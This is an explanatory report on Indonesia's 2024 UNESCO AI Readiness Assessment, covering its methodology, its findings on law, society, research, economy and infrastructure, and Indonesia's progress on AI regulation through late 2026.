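# Indonesia's UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment Report (2024)

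## How the assessment works and how Indonesia carried it out

The Indonesia Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report assesses how well prepared Indonesia was in 2024 to govern artificial intelligence (AI) by the ethical standard of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO carried out the assessment with Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo), which became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) in October 2024. Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete one. According to UNESCO (2024), the aim was to influence the AI policies and rules Indonesia was then developing. The partners presented the report in Jakarta on 4 October 2024, and UNESCO published it in February 2025.

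### The Recommendation and the questionnaire

The standard is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published 2022), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values and principles, then eleven policy areas in which governments should act, including data, gender, education, labour and health. States are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures that fit their constitutions. It has no fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would go out of date.

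The 193 states that adopted the text started with very different laws, budgets and networks. In paragraph 49, UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a "readiness assessment methodology" to help interested states find out where they stood at a given moment. The paragraph describes readiness as "a dynamic status", so an assessment covers a country at one point in time and can be repeated.

The result was the Readiness Assessment Methodology, or RAM, which UNESCO launched in Prague on 13 December 2022 along with a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment. *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questions, guidance on answering them and a model procedure for running an assessment. UNESCO staff wrote the first draft. More than 20 outside experts then worked on it in five groups, one for each of the five "dimensions" that the questions cover.

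UNESCO calls each question an indicator. Quantitative indicators take a number, and qualitative ones take a description, usually with follow-up questions. Most dimensions mix the two, as these examples show:

| Dimension | Answered with a number | Answered in words |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Score on the Open Data Inventory | Is there a national AI strategy, and does it have a budget? |
| Social and cultural | Gap between women and men in internet use | Is there a policy on AI's effects on the environment? |
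| Scientific and educational | AI publications per head of population | Do any courses teach both the technical and the ethical side of AI? |
| Economic | Share of job advertisements that require AI skills | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technical and infrastructural | Data centres per head of population | Does the country take part in setting standards for AI? |

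Five general questions come before these, including which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service.

For the data protection questions in the legal dimension, for example, the national team first enters the country's score on a cybersecurity index, for which UNESCO links to a comparison of countries on the website Comparitech. The team then states whether the country has a data protection law or, if not, whether one is being prepared, and gives its name and a link. Indonesia could answer yes, since its parliament had passed the Personal Data Protection Law in 2022.

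The team then answers eleven follow-up questions. It reports whether anyone has assessed if the law works, and whether people can control their data and have it deleted. It also covers notice and consent, transparency about how organisations use data, and whether organisations must collect as little as possible. It describes when the law requires an impact assessment, how the law treats sensitive information such as health records, and how the state enforces it and compensates victims. The last three questions concern different standards for public and private bodies, the legal protection of private life more generally, and whether a supervisory authority exists and with what mandate.

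Irakli Khodeli, who then headed the social and human sciences unit at UNESCO's Jakarta office, used the same example when the assessment began. According to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*, he said that the tool also covers how effectively such a law protects people's data. But nearly all the written follow-up questions concern what the law provides on paper, and the one on effectiveness is only about whether someone else has already evaluated it. A country with a well-drafted law and weak enforcement could give good answers to most of them, unless the team went beyond the questions. UNESCO encourages teams to do so, and to describe obstacles to putting a policy into practice even where no question covers them.

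### From preparation to publication

Each country may adapt UNESCO's model procedure. It begins with winning high-level political support, so that government agencies will give the assessors access, and assembling a national team at the same time. Ideally the team includes people from UNESCO, several ministries, universities, civil society and business. A local consultant may coordinate it.

Nezar Patria, the deputy minister at Kominfo, provided the political support in Indonesia. Green Network's *UNESCO dan Kominfo Luncurkan Alat Ukur Kesiapan Penerapan AI* (2024) reported that UNESCO and the ministry had been preparing since early 2024. The ministry had issued Circular Letter 9/2023, its guidance on AI ethics, shortly before. UNESCO's announcement credited a "national expert team" without listing its members. ANTARA, the state news agency, identified two of the experts involved as Bambang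 Riyanto Trilaksono and Hammam Riza, the head of KORIKA, an Indonesian organisation for AI research and innovation in industry. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the assessment through a UNESCO project called "Harnessing the Power of AI to Promote Equal Opportunities in the Digital World".

The next step in the model is a national launch, with speeches by senior officials, training for the team and an agreed plan of work. Indonesia held its launch in Jakarta on 27 May 2024. Earlier that year Patria had told ANTARA (2024) that the assessment had been running since March and that results would come around the end of June or early July, but by the launch the target had moved to September. Patria told InfoKomputer that the ministry had brought the launch forward from June, and called the process a "fast track" because an assessment usually takes six months. *Indonesia launches fast-tracked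 Unesco assessment of AI readiness* (Damazo-Santos, 2024) gives the same September target but refers to eight key areas instead of UNESCO's five dimensions. These are probably the eight headings within the legal dimension.

Consultations followed in July. On 11 July, speakers from UNESCO, Kominfo and KORIKA presented the Recommendation, the government's AI policy and the RAM at Universitas Syiah Kuala in Banda Aceh. Participants filled in questionnaires and discussed law, social and cultural effects, and investment in education, research and infrastructure. FMIPA USK (2024), the faculty that hosted the workshop, wrote that the answers would provide qualitative and quantitative data for the report. A similar workshop took place a week later at Hasanuddin University in Makassar, according to the provincial government's release *Presiden of Korika Akui Prof Zudan Pelaku Inovasi Teknologi AI*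 (Pemprov Sulsel, 2024).

Sources differ on where the workshops were held. UNESCO counted over 500 participants in five regions "from Aceh to Bali". ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum* (2025) lists four places: Jakarta, Aceh, Balikpapan and Makassar. A fifth workshop in Bali would reconcile the two accounts, but neither mentions one. UNESCO said that the participants came from government, universities, civil society and the private sector, but not how many came from each, which makes it harder to judge how much weight to give the consultations. The participants were not a representative sample of Indonesia's population, since they were people who accepted invitations to workshops on AI, at least two of which were held on university campuses.

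UNESCO's model also allows for a mid-term workshop, at which the team takes stock and looks for missing data. UNESCO does not mention one in its account of the Indonesian process. The model then calls for a concluding workshop, where the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment. The event of 4 October 2024 in South Jakarta, which OpenGov Asia's *AI Readiness* (2024) described as the submission of the report, seems to have partly served this purpose. Five days later, UNESCO announced in a single release that the assessment was complete and that the report was open for review by invited stakeholders. The findings that newspapers carried in October therefore came from a version still under review.

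The report was published about four months after the handover. *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia?* (Wibawa, 2025) places publication in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, which met in February 2025. The fast-tracked assessment had reached the handover a little over four months after its launch, but the full process from launch to publication took more than eight months. In Chile, one of the first countries to use the RAM with McGovern funding, UNESCO worked with the government and an outside consultancy for about a year before publishing, a few months longer than in Indonesia.

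In the model's last stage, a state may ask UNESCO to reassess it later and track its progress against the first report. Indonesia does not seem to have done this yet. In May 2026 Wibawa, by then Indonesia's deputy permanent delegate to UNESCO, described the RAM as a way to map the country's regulation, skills and data governance. RRI's *Indonesia Advances Ethical AI Readiness with UNESCO Framework* (2026), which reported the remarks, does not mention a second assessment.

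### What the method can and cannot show

UNESCO did not design the RAM to rank countries, and the questionnaire has no formula for combining the answers into a score. UNESCO says it wants governments to learn from one another, though it leaves room for comparing countries on particular topics. Commercial indices do rank countries. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index placed Indonesia 46th of 62 in 2023. The RAM covers law and culture in more detail than most such indices, but its results don't show whether Indonesia is ahead of Malaysia or Vietnam. OpenGov Asia wrote that completing the assessment positioned Indonesia as a regional leader. Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete it, but that does not show that it is more prepared for AI than its neighbors.

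UNESCO fills in many of the figures in advance from public datasets, above all on infrastructure, and lets countries correct them. This saves work and lets the team compare the figures with the descriptive answers and draw conclusions from both. It also means that a figure in a 2024 assessment may date from an earlier year. For example, UNESCO points teams to the World Economic Forum's 2021 gender gap report for the shares of women and men who graduate in science and engineering. *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (Tasyarani, 2025) lists findings from the Indonesian report, and two of them are statistics of this kind, the ratio of women to men online and the shares of science graduates. The Indonesian exercise could add to existing statistics mostly through the descriptive answers and the workshops.

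Teams may also leave questions unanswered. UNESCO accepts that the list is too long for every country to complete, and requires only enough information to cover each category. Where an international dataset leaves a country out, the team may use local data, even if they are not fully comparable. One of UNESCO's aims is to prompt governments to collect missing data, which a questionnaire limited to figures every country already has would not do. Because of this flexibility, two country reports may rest on quite different sets of answers.

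A harder problem is that Kominfo, the ministry in charge of AI, was a partner in assessing its own guidance on AI ethics. UNESCO's methodology assigns the work to an independent consultant or research organisation, supported by a national team that includes the ministry responsible for AI. Kominfo helped to organise the consultations, and its official gave one of the main talks in Banda Aceh. The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025) calls the finished work a joint publication of the government and UNESCO.

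UNESCO has practical reasons for this arrangement. Assessors need officials to give them documents and data, and the methodology suggests going back to senior supporters when something is hard to get. The assessment is also meant to produce a roadmap, which the government is more likely to follow if it helped to write it. Both reasons are sensible, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. The report's criticism of the government is therefore somewhat more credible than its praise, since a partner in the assessment had reason to soften the criticism.

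The questionnaire's coverage is also dated. No question in the 2023 version names generative AI or general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks before the Prague launch. The closest are two questions about whether enough online text and data exist to train AI systems in a country's official and indigenous languages, and a group on data centres and cloud computing. None deals with how a government would test a powerful model or respond if a foreign supplier withdrew one. A national team was free to raise such matters, though nothing in the questionnaire would have prompted it to, and Patria did mention AI newsreaders on Indonesian television at the launch.

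In a submission to a United Nations commission, UNESCO (2025) listed "refining the methodology" of the RAM and synthesizing the assessments completed so far among the tasks of the third round of McGovern funding. By then more than 70 countries were using the RAM. UNESCO does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire by December 2026.

Deputy minister Patria pointed to a different gap at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Bangkok on 25 June 2025. Patria said that the assessment had given Indonesia a comprehensive view of its AI development, but that the method focuses heavily on adopting technology. Patria considered the most important next step to be evaluating the country's readiness for "digital technology sovereignty", which usually means control over the technology, data and infrastructure on which a country depends. The criticism about adoption is overstated, since much of the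 questionnaire concerns law, education and social effects, but the point about sovereignty is fair. The questionnaire has little more than one follow-up question on dependence, in the economic dimension, about whether the AI services that companies buy tend to be domestic or imported.

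## What the assessment found

According to the published findings, Indonesian companies were adopting AI quickly, but research lacked money, skilled workers were scarce and few people knew that AI can discriminate. When UNESCO announced the report in October 2024, it listed three key findings: worries about jobs, low awareness of bias, and underfunded AI research. Most of the figures came out in 2025, in Wibawa's February article and a June interview with Khodeli, who by then headed UNESCO's Ethics of AI Unit. Khodeli was optimistic overall. According to Tasyarani, he called AI "a great opportunity" and said the Indonesian authorities had been "very serious" about the assessment.

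Two other assessments from 2025 can be used to check these findings. In *Laying the Groundwork for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Sajida and Pratiwi (2025) reviewed the RAM's five dimensions using laws, government plans and earlier studies. They submitted it in December 2024, before UNESCO published the full report. They did no interviews and discuss each dimension in general terms instead of answering the questionnaire's indicators one by one.

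Komdigi and the British government launched the other report, the AI Policy Dialogue Country Report, on 28 July 2025. According to VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report* (2025), it followed seven sessions with more than 100 participants and complements the RAM. The two reports are not fully independent, because the same ministry helped produce both.

### Law

Indonesia had three main documents on AI and data in 2024, and only the PDP Law was binding.

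The national AI strategy, known as Stranas KA, covers 2020 to 2045. Its eight chapters include ones on ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and research. *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Republik Indonesia 2020-2045* (2020) describes the strategy as a reference for ministries, local governments and others who work with AI. Sajida and Pratiwi considered its treatment of ethics thin, with little on algorithmic bias, fairness or privacy. They also criticised its lack of detailed targets, timelines and measures of success.

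According to *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025), Circular Letter 9/2023 contains ethical guidelines for public and private operators of electronic systems that use AI. Because the circular is guidance, an operator that ignores it faces a penalty only if the same conduct breaks another rule.

The PDP Law of 2022 protects personal data whatever technology an organisation uses, so it covers AI systems that process such data. It gave organisations two years to comply, until October 2024. The assessors finished their work just as that period was ending, so they could have seen little evidence of how well the state would enforce the law.

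UNESCO's announcement mentions only the circular letter. UNESCO supports new regulations based on the circular and asks that they stay up to date with "global consensus". This suggests the assessors saw the circular as a reasonable starting point that needed legal force. Neither the announcement nor the officials' remarks at the handover included a verdict on how well the PDP Law or the AI strategy was working.

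The other two assessments are more direct. According to The Star's *Regulatory gaps in AI adoption* (2025), the AI Policy Dialogue report criticised weak enforcement of the PDP Law and of the One Data Initiative, a government programme to standardise official data and share them between agencies. The report also noted that Indonesia had no specific rules for the responsible use of AI in digital services. These criticisms are fairly credible because the ministry helped to write them, as it did with the RAM report.

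Sajida and Pratiwi also found that the courts were not properly enforcing the PDP Law. They argued that the law leaves gaps on mass surveillance and automated decisions about people. Their claim about automated decisions is somewhat overstated, since Article 10 lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing if these affect them significantly. But they found no standard procedure for telling citizens that an AI system had helped to decide, for example, who receives welfare. The RAM includes a general question about this, and by their account Indonesia's answer would have been no. They added that Kominfo had no explicit mandate to oversee AI.

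Enforcement remained a concern after both assessments. In *Rules in Action*, Noer and Putra (2025) still warned of weak enforcement and fragmented policy in October 2025. In an opinion piece, *Indonesia's largest AI experiment barely has safety net*, Halim (2026) criticised the head of the National Economic Council for presenting it as a triumph that AI was "cleaning" the personal data of 270 million Indonesians across eight ministries. If that figure is right, the project involves the data of nearly the whole population.

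### Society and culture

UNESCO reported that awareness of AI's potential to reinforce bias was "relatively low", despite Indonesia's ethnic diversity. The concern is that a system built by a narrow group of people, or from data about one, may work badly for everyone else. Hammam Riza, one of the national experts, described the finding differently at the handover, saying that unequal access to information increases the potential for bias and that the public needed to learn more about AI, according to ANTARA's *Kominfo UNESCO selesaikan penilaian kesiapan Indonesia gunakan AI*. VOI also reported the finding as a gap in access to information. An information campaign would do more to raise awareness of bias, the problem UNESCO described, than to address unequal access as a cause of it.

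It is unclear how the assessors measured awareness. UNESCO's questionnaire covers trust in AI and in government websites but has no indicator for awareness of bias, so the finding probably rests on the workshops. UNESCO gave no percentage and did not say what "relatively" refers to. The finding is still plausible. Sajida and Pratiwi wrote that public programmes such as Siberkreasi, the ministry's digital literacy campaign, often teach basic internet use instead of critical thinking about AI, and do not reach marginal groups.

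The workshops probably also produced the finding on rural and urban opinion. UNESCO reported that people from rural areas focused on how AI would affect jobs, while those from urban areas stressed responsible use. That would make sense if rural workers had fewer other jobs to turn to. However, UNESCO did not report how many rural people took part, and the known workshops took place in the cities of Jakarta, Banda Aceh, Balikpapan and Makassar. News outlets changed the finding when they repeated it. ANTARA reported a difference between rural and urban society as a whole, and VOI wrote of job shifts "in rural areas", as if the assessment had measured them there. UNESCO reported that people were worried about jobs, but did not estimate how many jobs AI had replaced or would replace.

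The first of Khodeli's two figures on women and technology is a ratio of female to male internet users of 0.842, or about 84 women online for every 100 men. Women would make up about 46 percent of Indonesian internet users. Under the RAM, this figure should come from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, or, if it has none, from an estimate based on Facebook's users. Khodeli's number could come from either source, and would be less certain if it were the Facebook estimate. Either way, it covers only whether people use the internet, not how often they use it or whether they use AI.

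Tasyarani wrote that 12.39 percent of women graduated from programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), compared with 26.91 percent of men. These are shares of women and men who complete higher education, not of all women and men. The *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* (2023) defines the measure this way and takes its data from UNESCO. A male graduate is thus about 2.2 times as likely as a female graduate to have studied STEM.

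The 12 percent figure is different from women's share of Indonesia's STEM graduates, which Our World in Data tracks in *Share of women graduating from STEM programs in tertiary education*. If equal numbers of women and men graduated, the percentages for women and men would put women at about 32 percent of STEM graduates, and the share would be higher if more women than men graduated overall. The gap is large on either measure, but someone who confused them would think that Indonesian engineering and computing courses had far fewer women than they do.

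The STEM figure is also old. A statistics page, *Indonesia - Female Share of Graduates in STEM*, gives 12.39 percent for 2018, though its label mixes up the two measures. The figure probably reached the 2024 assessment through the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2021* (2021), the RAM's source for this indicator. Most 2018 graduates had chosen their subject years before Indonesia had an AI strategy, so the figure cannot show whether the strategy changed anything. Tasyarani added that Indonesia lags behind other Southeast Asian countries on both figures.

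### Research and education

UNESCO found that AI research in Indonesia was underfunded compared with neighbouring countries. Bambang Riyanto Trilaksono, the other expert ANTARA quoted at the handover, said low funding had contributed to gaps in the country's AI development.

The figure usually cited for this finding comes from Wibawa, who wrote that Indonesia spends about 0.2 percent of its GDP on research, while the global average is around 2 percent. Both numbers cover research in all fields, so they show that Indonesian research is poorly funded in general, but not how much of the money goes to AI. The RAM has a separate question on government funding for AI research, but UNESCO's announcement does not include an answer to it.

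Sajida and Pratiwi give the same 0.2 percent and cite the government's long-term development plan for 2025 to 2045. The assessment probably used the same national statistic, so the two sources may not confirm each other independently. Sajida and Pratiwi compare Indonesia with the 2.4 percent average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Wibawa compares it with the world. Neither comparison supports UNESCO's claim about the region, because a country can be far below both averages and still spend about as much as its neighbours. That claim may well be true, but supporting it would take figures for Malaysia, Vietnam or Thailand.

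Wibawa also wrote that the report describes AI research as gaining momentum, thanks to universities, government initiatives and companies. This is compatible with low funding, since research can grow quickly from a small base. Sajida and Pratiwi were more critical, writing that Indonesia trailed its neighbours in AI publications and patents, and that leading universities worked largely in isolation from each other, from industry and from government. However, their evidence on publications and patents came from a 2018 report, which predates the strategy and the recent growth Wibawa mentions.

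The figure for teaching is even less well supported. The AI Readiness Assessment Report states that fewer than 20 percent of Indonesian universities offer an AI degree or include an AI course in computer science, and credits a document from the education ministry. However, the reference it gives, Permendagri 15/2024, is a regulation of the Ministry of Home Affairs. The number may be correct, but it needs a better source before anyone uses it as a baseline. Komdigi's own book on AI talent lists a shortage of teachers and facilities among the obstacles but gives no figure.

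### Workers and the economy

Khodeli told The Jakarta Post that Indonesia needs 9 million additional technology workers by 2030. The Star's article on the AI Policy Dialogue attributes this figure to the RAM report, so its appearance in both assessments isn't independent evidence.

Khodeli's figure is probably much older than the assessment. For years Indonesian officials have quoted a World Bank estimate that the country would need 9 million digital workers between 2015 and 2030, or about 600,000 a year. If his figure comes from that estimate, much of the period had already passed when he gave it, and some of those workers had presumably entered the labour market. Treating it as a need that began in 2025 would give about 1.8 million new workers a year, three times the original rate. Digital workers are also a much broader category than AI specialists, so the figure is a poor guide to how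 many machine learning engineers Indonesia should train.

The general claim that skills lag behind use has better support. After receiving the report, deputy minister Patria said that digital talent was the problem to solve first. He described the growth of AI in industry as massive and aggressive, and said that civil society still lacked knowledge and skills, according to InfoKomputer (2024). A Microsoft and LinkedIn survey cited by Wibawa found that 92 percent of Indonesian knowledge workers used generative AI in 2024, compared with 75 percent worldwide. Knowledge workers are a small and relatively well-educated part of the labour force, and using a chatbot at work takes much less skill than building or auditing an AI system.

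The AI Policy Dialogue report put national spending on AI at 1.38 trillion rupiah in 2022 and projected 5.36 trillion for 2027. The Star reported that e-commerce and banking had adopted more AI than other sectors, while AI in healthcare was still mostly at the pilot stage. According to the report, the state, universities and business cooperated poorly because institutional mandates were unclear and the government gave too little support. The National University of Singapore recorded a similar concern about weak links between startups, universities and large companies at a roundtable it held in Jakarta in May 2025 (NUS, 2026).

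UNESCO's announcement has no figures for the RAM's economic indicators, such as companies' spending on AI services or high-tech exports.

### Infrastructure

Infrastructure is not among UNESCO's three key findings. UNESCO does recommend giving researchers and startups outside the capital equal access to resources and infrastructure, which implies that the assessors found these concentrated in Jakarta. Neither UNESCO nor the officials at the handover gave figures for connectivity, data centres or computing.

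Sajida and Pratiwi cite an estimate from the 2020 AI strategy that about 60 percent of Indonesians had reliable internet service, mainly through mobile networks. More than 80 percent of city dwellers had it, but fewer than half of rural households did. The 2025 AI Policy Dialogue report lists 57 million people without reliable access, nearly 20 percent of the population. These figures suggest that coverage rose from about 60 to 80 percent in roughly five years, though the two documents may define "reliable" differently.

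Iradat Wirid, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada, said in August 2025 that digital infrastructure was still largely concentrated in Java, especially Jakarta. Wirid cited UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) as one of several indices showing that Indonesia was not fully prepared for new technologies such as AI.

Computing capacity has probably changed most since the assessment. Sajida and Pratiwi wrote that Indonesia had too few data centres, that most companies relied on foreign cloud providers, and that the country's high-performance computers could not support significant AI research. The data centre claim again draws on the 2018 report. By 2025 Nvidia, Tencent, Alibaba and Microsoft were investing in Indonesian infrastructure, and the country had Southeast Asia's second-largest data centre equipped for AI, according to NUS. The same roundtable still identified shortages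 of high-performance cloud services and graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems.

The consultancy KPMG (2026) described a data-centre market moving from rented space for ordinary servers towards large facilities designed for AI. More of these facilities would improve Indonesia's results if it repeated the assessment, because the RAM measures data centres per head and the distance to the nearest one. But it has no indicator for the number of AI chips, or for whether a university in Sulawesi can afford to use them. Infrastructure capacity and the availability of data are still among the gaps that the ministry, Komdigi, aims to close with its AI roadmap for 2025 to 2029 (OECD, 2026).

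## What the report recommended and what Indonesia has done

UNESCO's October 2024 announcement lists three main recommendations: AI regulation that builds on the ministry's circular, a national AI agency, and fairer access to AI education and infrastructure. By early December 2026 the government had drafted the regulation but apparently not brought it into force. It was planning a task force instead of an agency, and it had set training targets for the country as a whole.

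### The three recommendations

UNESCO asked that future rules based on Circular Letter 9/2023 be comprehensive and keep up with "global consensus". Nobody can enforce the circular itself. It contains no sanctions and has no place in Indonesia's official hierarchy of legislation, according to Nandini's *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a set of written answers from the ministry's legal bureau.

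UNESCO's announcement doesn't specify whether the new rules should be a law passed by parliament, a presidential regulation or a ministerial one. It also doesn't specify which consensus the rules should follow. The European Union has a binding AI Act with fines, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a voluntary guide. A government could follow either and claim to meet the recommendation. A reasonable test is whether Indonesia has a binding rule in force, an authority that can enforce it and a way to update it.

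The second recommendation is a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate policy, set standards, keep rules consistent across sectors and bring together government, companies, universities and civil society. This would address unclear mandates, since many ministries deal with AI and Kominfo had no explicit authority to oversee it. UNESCO did not say in the announcement whether the agency should be independent, who should fund it or whether it could overrule a ministry. It also wanted the agency to guide both investment and regulation, which could create a conflict of interest because an agency that has to attract AI companies has a reason to regulate them leniently. To carry out the recommendation, Indonesia would need to give the agency at least its own legal mandate, staff and budget.

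Third, UNESCO recommended fairer access to AI education, infrastructure and other "resources", above all for researchers and startup founders outside Jakarta. "Resources" could mean grants, data, teachers or computing time, which differ greatly in cost. Success would mean more funded researchers, courses or affordable computing outside Jakarta, but UNESCO's announcement gives no regional baseline figures for measuring progress.

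### From the circular to the draft regulations

At the assessment's launch in May 2024, Hario Bismo Kuntarto of the ministry, Kominfo, said it would take the RAM and UNESCO's Recommendation into account in its AI policy. Kuntarto also hoped the RAM would clarify how to enforce the circular further, according to Rumah Pemilu.

The ministry had not decided what legal form its AI regulation would take when it received the report. In January 2025, deputy minister Nezar Patria said it might draft either a presidential or a ministerial regulation to complement the circular, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes detailed national regulation on artificial intelligence*.

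In August 2025 the ministry released a white paper on a national AI roadmap, along with draft ethics guidelines. The white paper was needed because the 2020 strategy had struggled to keep up with generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, and it has action plans for the AI ecosystem, development priorities and financing. The consultation closed on 22 August after more than 400 formal submissions, according to Apolitical's *Indonesia building a national AI roadmap through cross government consultation*. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, instead describe a consultation involving 443 members of a task force from government, universities and industry. If the submissions came from those members, the consultation reached few people outside the task force.

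The ministry then began turning both documents into presidential regulations, one on the roadmap and one on ethics. It repeatedly missed its own timetable:

- In October 2025, the government moved the rules to 2026, as Asia News Network's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* reported.
- In January 2026, a research brief for parliament by DPR RI (2026) called the two regulations a government priority for the year.
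- In February, Kuniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities*, described the ethics regulation as 90 percent complete and awaiting the president's signature.
- By late June, the ministry had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat, the office that handles legislation for the president, according to Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*.
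- On 27 July, the ministry announced that drafting was complete, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* recorded. Patria said a day later that the ministries had finished their review and that only the president's approval was missing, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

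*Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026) blamed the delay on long consultations and coordination between ministries. Some of the proposed provisions covered matters that other ministries traditionally regulate. In July, Noer and Putra still expected the president to sign by the end of 2026 if nothing else went wrong.

President Prabowo Subianto does not appear to have signed either regulation by early December 2026. On 12 November, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This could be a pending regulation or a new one. Juwita counted two drafts in June, but in July MLex and Digital Policy Alert referred to a single regulation on the roadmap and ethics, so the ministry may have merged them.

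### What the ethics draft requires

The ethics draft is risk-based, meaning that its demands grow with the harm an AI system could do. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, carried a summary of the version dated 27 January 2026, which has three levels:

| Risk level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that threaten users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public without a legal basis; social scoring that decides who gets a service |
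| High | Uses of sensitive personal data, or uses with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to essential services | AI in health, employment, education, law enforcement or finance |
| Low | Uses with little or no threat to rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

Companies would assess their own systems for bias, accountability, privacy and social risks. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write in a separate note on the ethics draft that companies would use questionnaires and report the results periodically to the relevant ministry. Ministries would also receive complaints, pass them to the company concerned and report regularly on their sectors. The communications ministry would run a shared monitoring system, but the draft does not explain how it would work. Ministries and companies would have two years to prepare.

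The monitoring rules exempt sensitive defence and security uses, as well as non-commercial research and testing. The draft has no licensing system or full sanctions regime. Mondaq's summary does not describe an explicit ban on uses with unacceptable risk, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that went ahead with such a use. The face recognition example is also narrow, because it would not cover a public agency with a legal basis for its cameras.

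Self-assessment depends heavily on how a company classifies its system, and companies have an obvious reason to call their products low-risk. The experts Kuniawan cited considered the definitions of risk unclear. They also warned that compliance requirements overlapped and that the government had not settled who would enforce the rules. Noer and Putra defended the lighter approach, arguing that Indonesian regulators could not yet enforce a strict regime. They are probably right about capacity, given the weak enforcement of the PDP Law. But regulators with limited capacity should concentrate enforcement on a few dangerous uses rather than leave all of them to self-assessment.

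Noer and Putra reported that the government intends to use AI to decide which poor households qualify for cash transfers, and compared this with Australia's "Robodebt" scandal. In that case, an automated system averaged people's incomes over time and sent false debt notices to those with irregular hours. The Indonesian system would be high-risk under the draft because it affects an essential public service. A family wrongly rejected by the system could complain to a ministry, possibly the one running it. Mondaq's summary mentions follow-up of complaints but no right to compensation or to an independent appeal.

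Patria described stricter rules in August 2026. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reported that developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage, disclose information about their models, notify users and label AI-generated content. Systems that affect the public would need meaningful human oversight and explainable, auditable algorithms. Patria also promised extra safeguards for healthcare and finance. In late October, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (Antara News, 2026) reported that Patria was still calling for strong risk mitigation in both sectors. The duty to notify users would help close a gap that Sajida and Pratiwi found in public services.

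Patria was especially concerned about AI agents. Once an agent acts, Patria said, "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit". Noer and Putra had written a month earlier that the drafts dated from 2025 and did not deal with agents, and Mondaq's summary of the January version lists no provision specific to them. The ministry may have revised the text since January, or Patria may have been applying its general principles to a newer problem. Noer and Putra proposed reviewing the rules every two or three years to avoid a full rewrite each time. This would help meet UNESCO's request that regulation stay up to date, though even two years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

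### A task force instead of an agency

Indonesia does not seem to have created a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence or drafted plans for one. The closest equivalent is the National AI Coordination Task Force in Article 9 of the draft roadmap. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, the communications minister would lead the task force, and other ministries, academics, associations and civil society would take part. It would monitor how ministries carry out the roadmap, prevent overlapping rules and align technical standards so that government agencies can exchange data securely.

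The drafts give the agency's other proposed jobs to several bodies. The investment ministry and Danantara, the state investment fund, would lead on financing. Individual ministries would monitor AI ethics in their own sectors. The ethics draft also allows, but does not require, the communications ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum, where officials, companies, academics, civil society and the media would discuss how to apply the rules.

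A task force costs less than an agency and can start sooner, and health or finance regulators know their own sectors better than a new central body would. Keeping investment with Danantara also avoids part of the conflict of interest in UNESCO's proposal. But the communications minister has the same rank as the ministers whose work the task force would coordinate, and has a stake in disputes over their responsibilities, which have already helped delay the drafts. An agency would solve this problem only if the president gave it authority over the ministries, which UNESCO did not ask for in its announcement.

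A task force led by the ministry therefore carries out part of the recommendation. It could coordinate policy and align some standards, but it would not be a separate institution, and Fitrianggraeni and Putri do not mention a budget or permanent staff.

### Access outside the capital

The roadmap white paper aims to train 100,000 AI professionals a year and to have 20 million citizens understand the basics of AI by 2029, according to Apolitical. The government has started an "AI Talent Factory" to help meet the first target. Both targets are national, and 20 million people are only about 7 percent of the population, so the government could reach the second without training anyone outside Java.

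The roadmap draft would also reform curricula from primary school to university and require investors to include plans to develop local talent. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) adds that the draft suggests fiscal incentives for AI researchers, which could ease the funding gap UNESCO found. The main new source of money would be a "sovereign AI fund" under Danantara. Neither Reuters nor Fitrianggraeni and Putri say how much the fund would hold or whether any of it would go to regional universities.

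Noer and Putra found that a few ministries had taught civil servants about AI with help from global technology companies, but called these efforts sporadic and insufficient. In July 2026 the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs presented four steps to close gaps in AI use, concentrating on education, health, financial services and the public sector, according to CNN Indonesia's *Komdigi Ungkap 4 Langkah Strategis Tutup Kesenjangan AI di Indonesia* (2026). UNESCO's recommendation had focused mostly on places rather than sectors.

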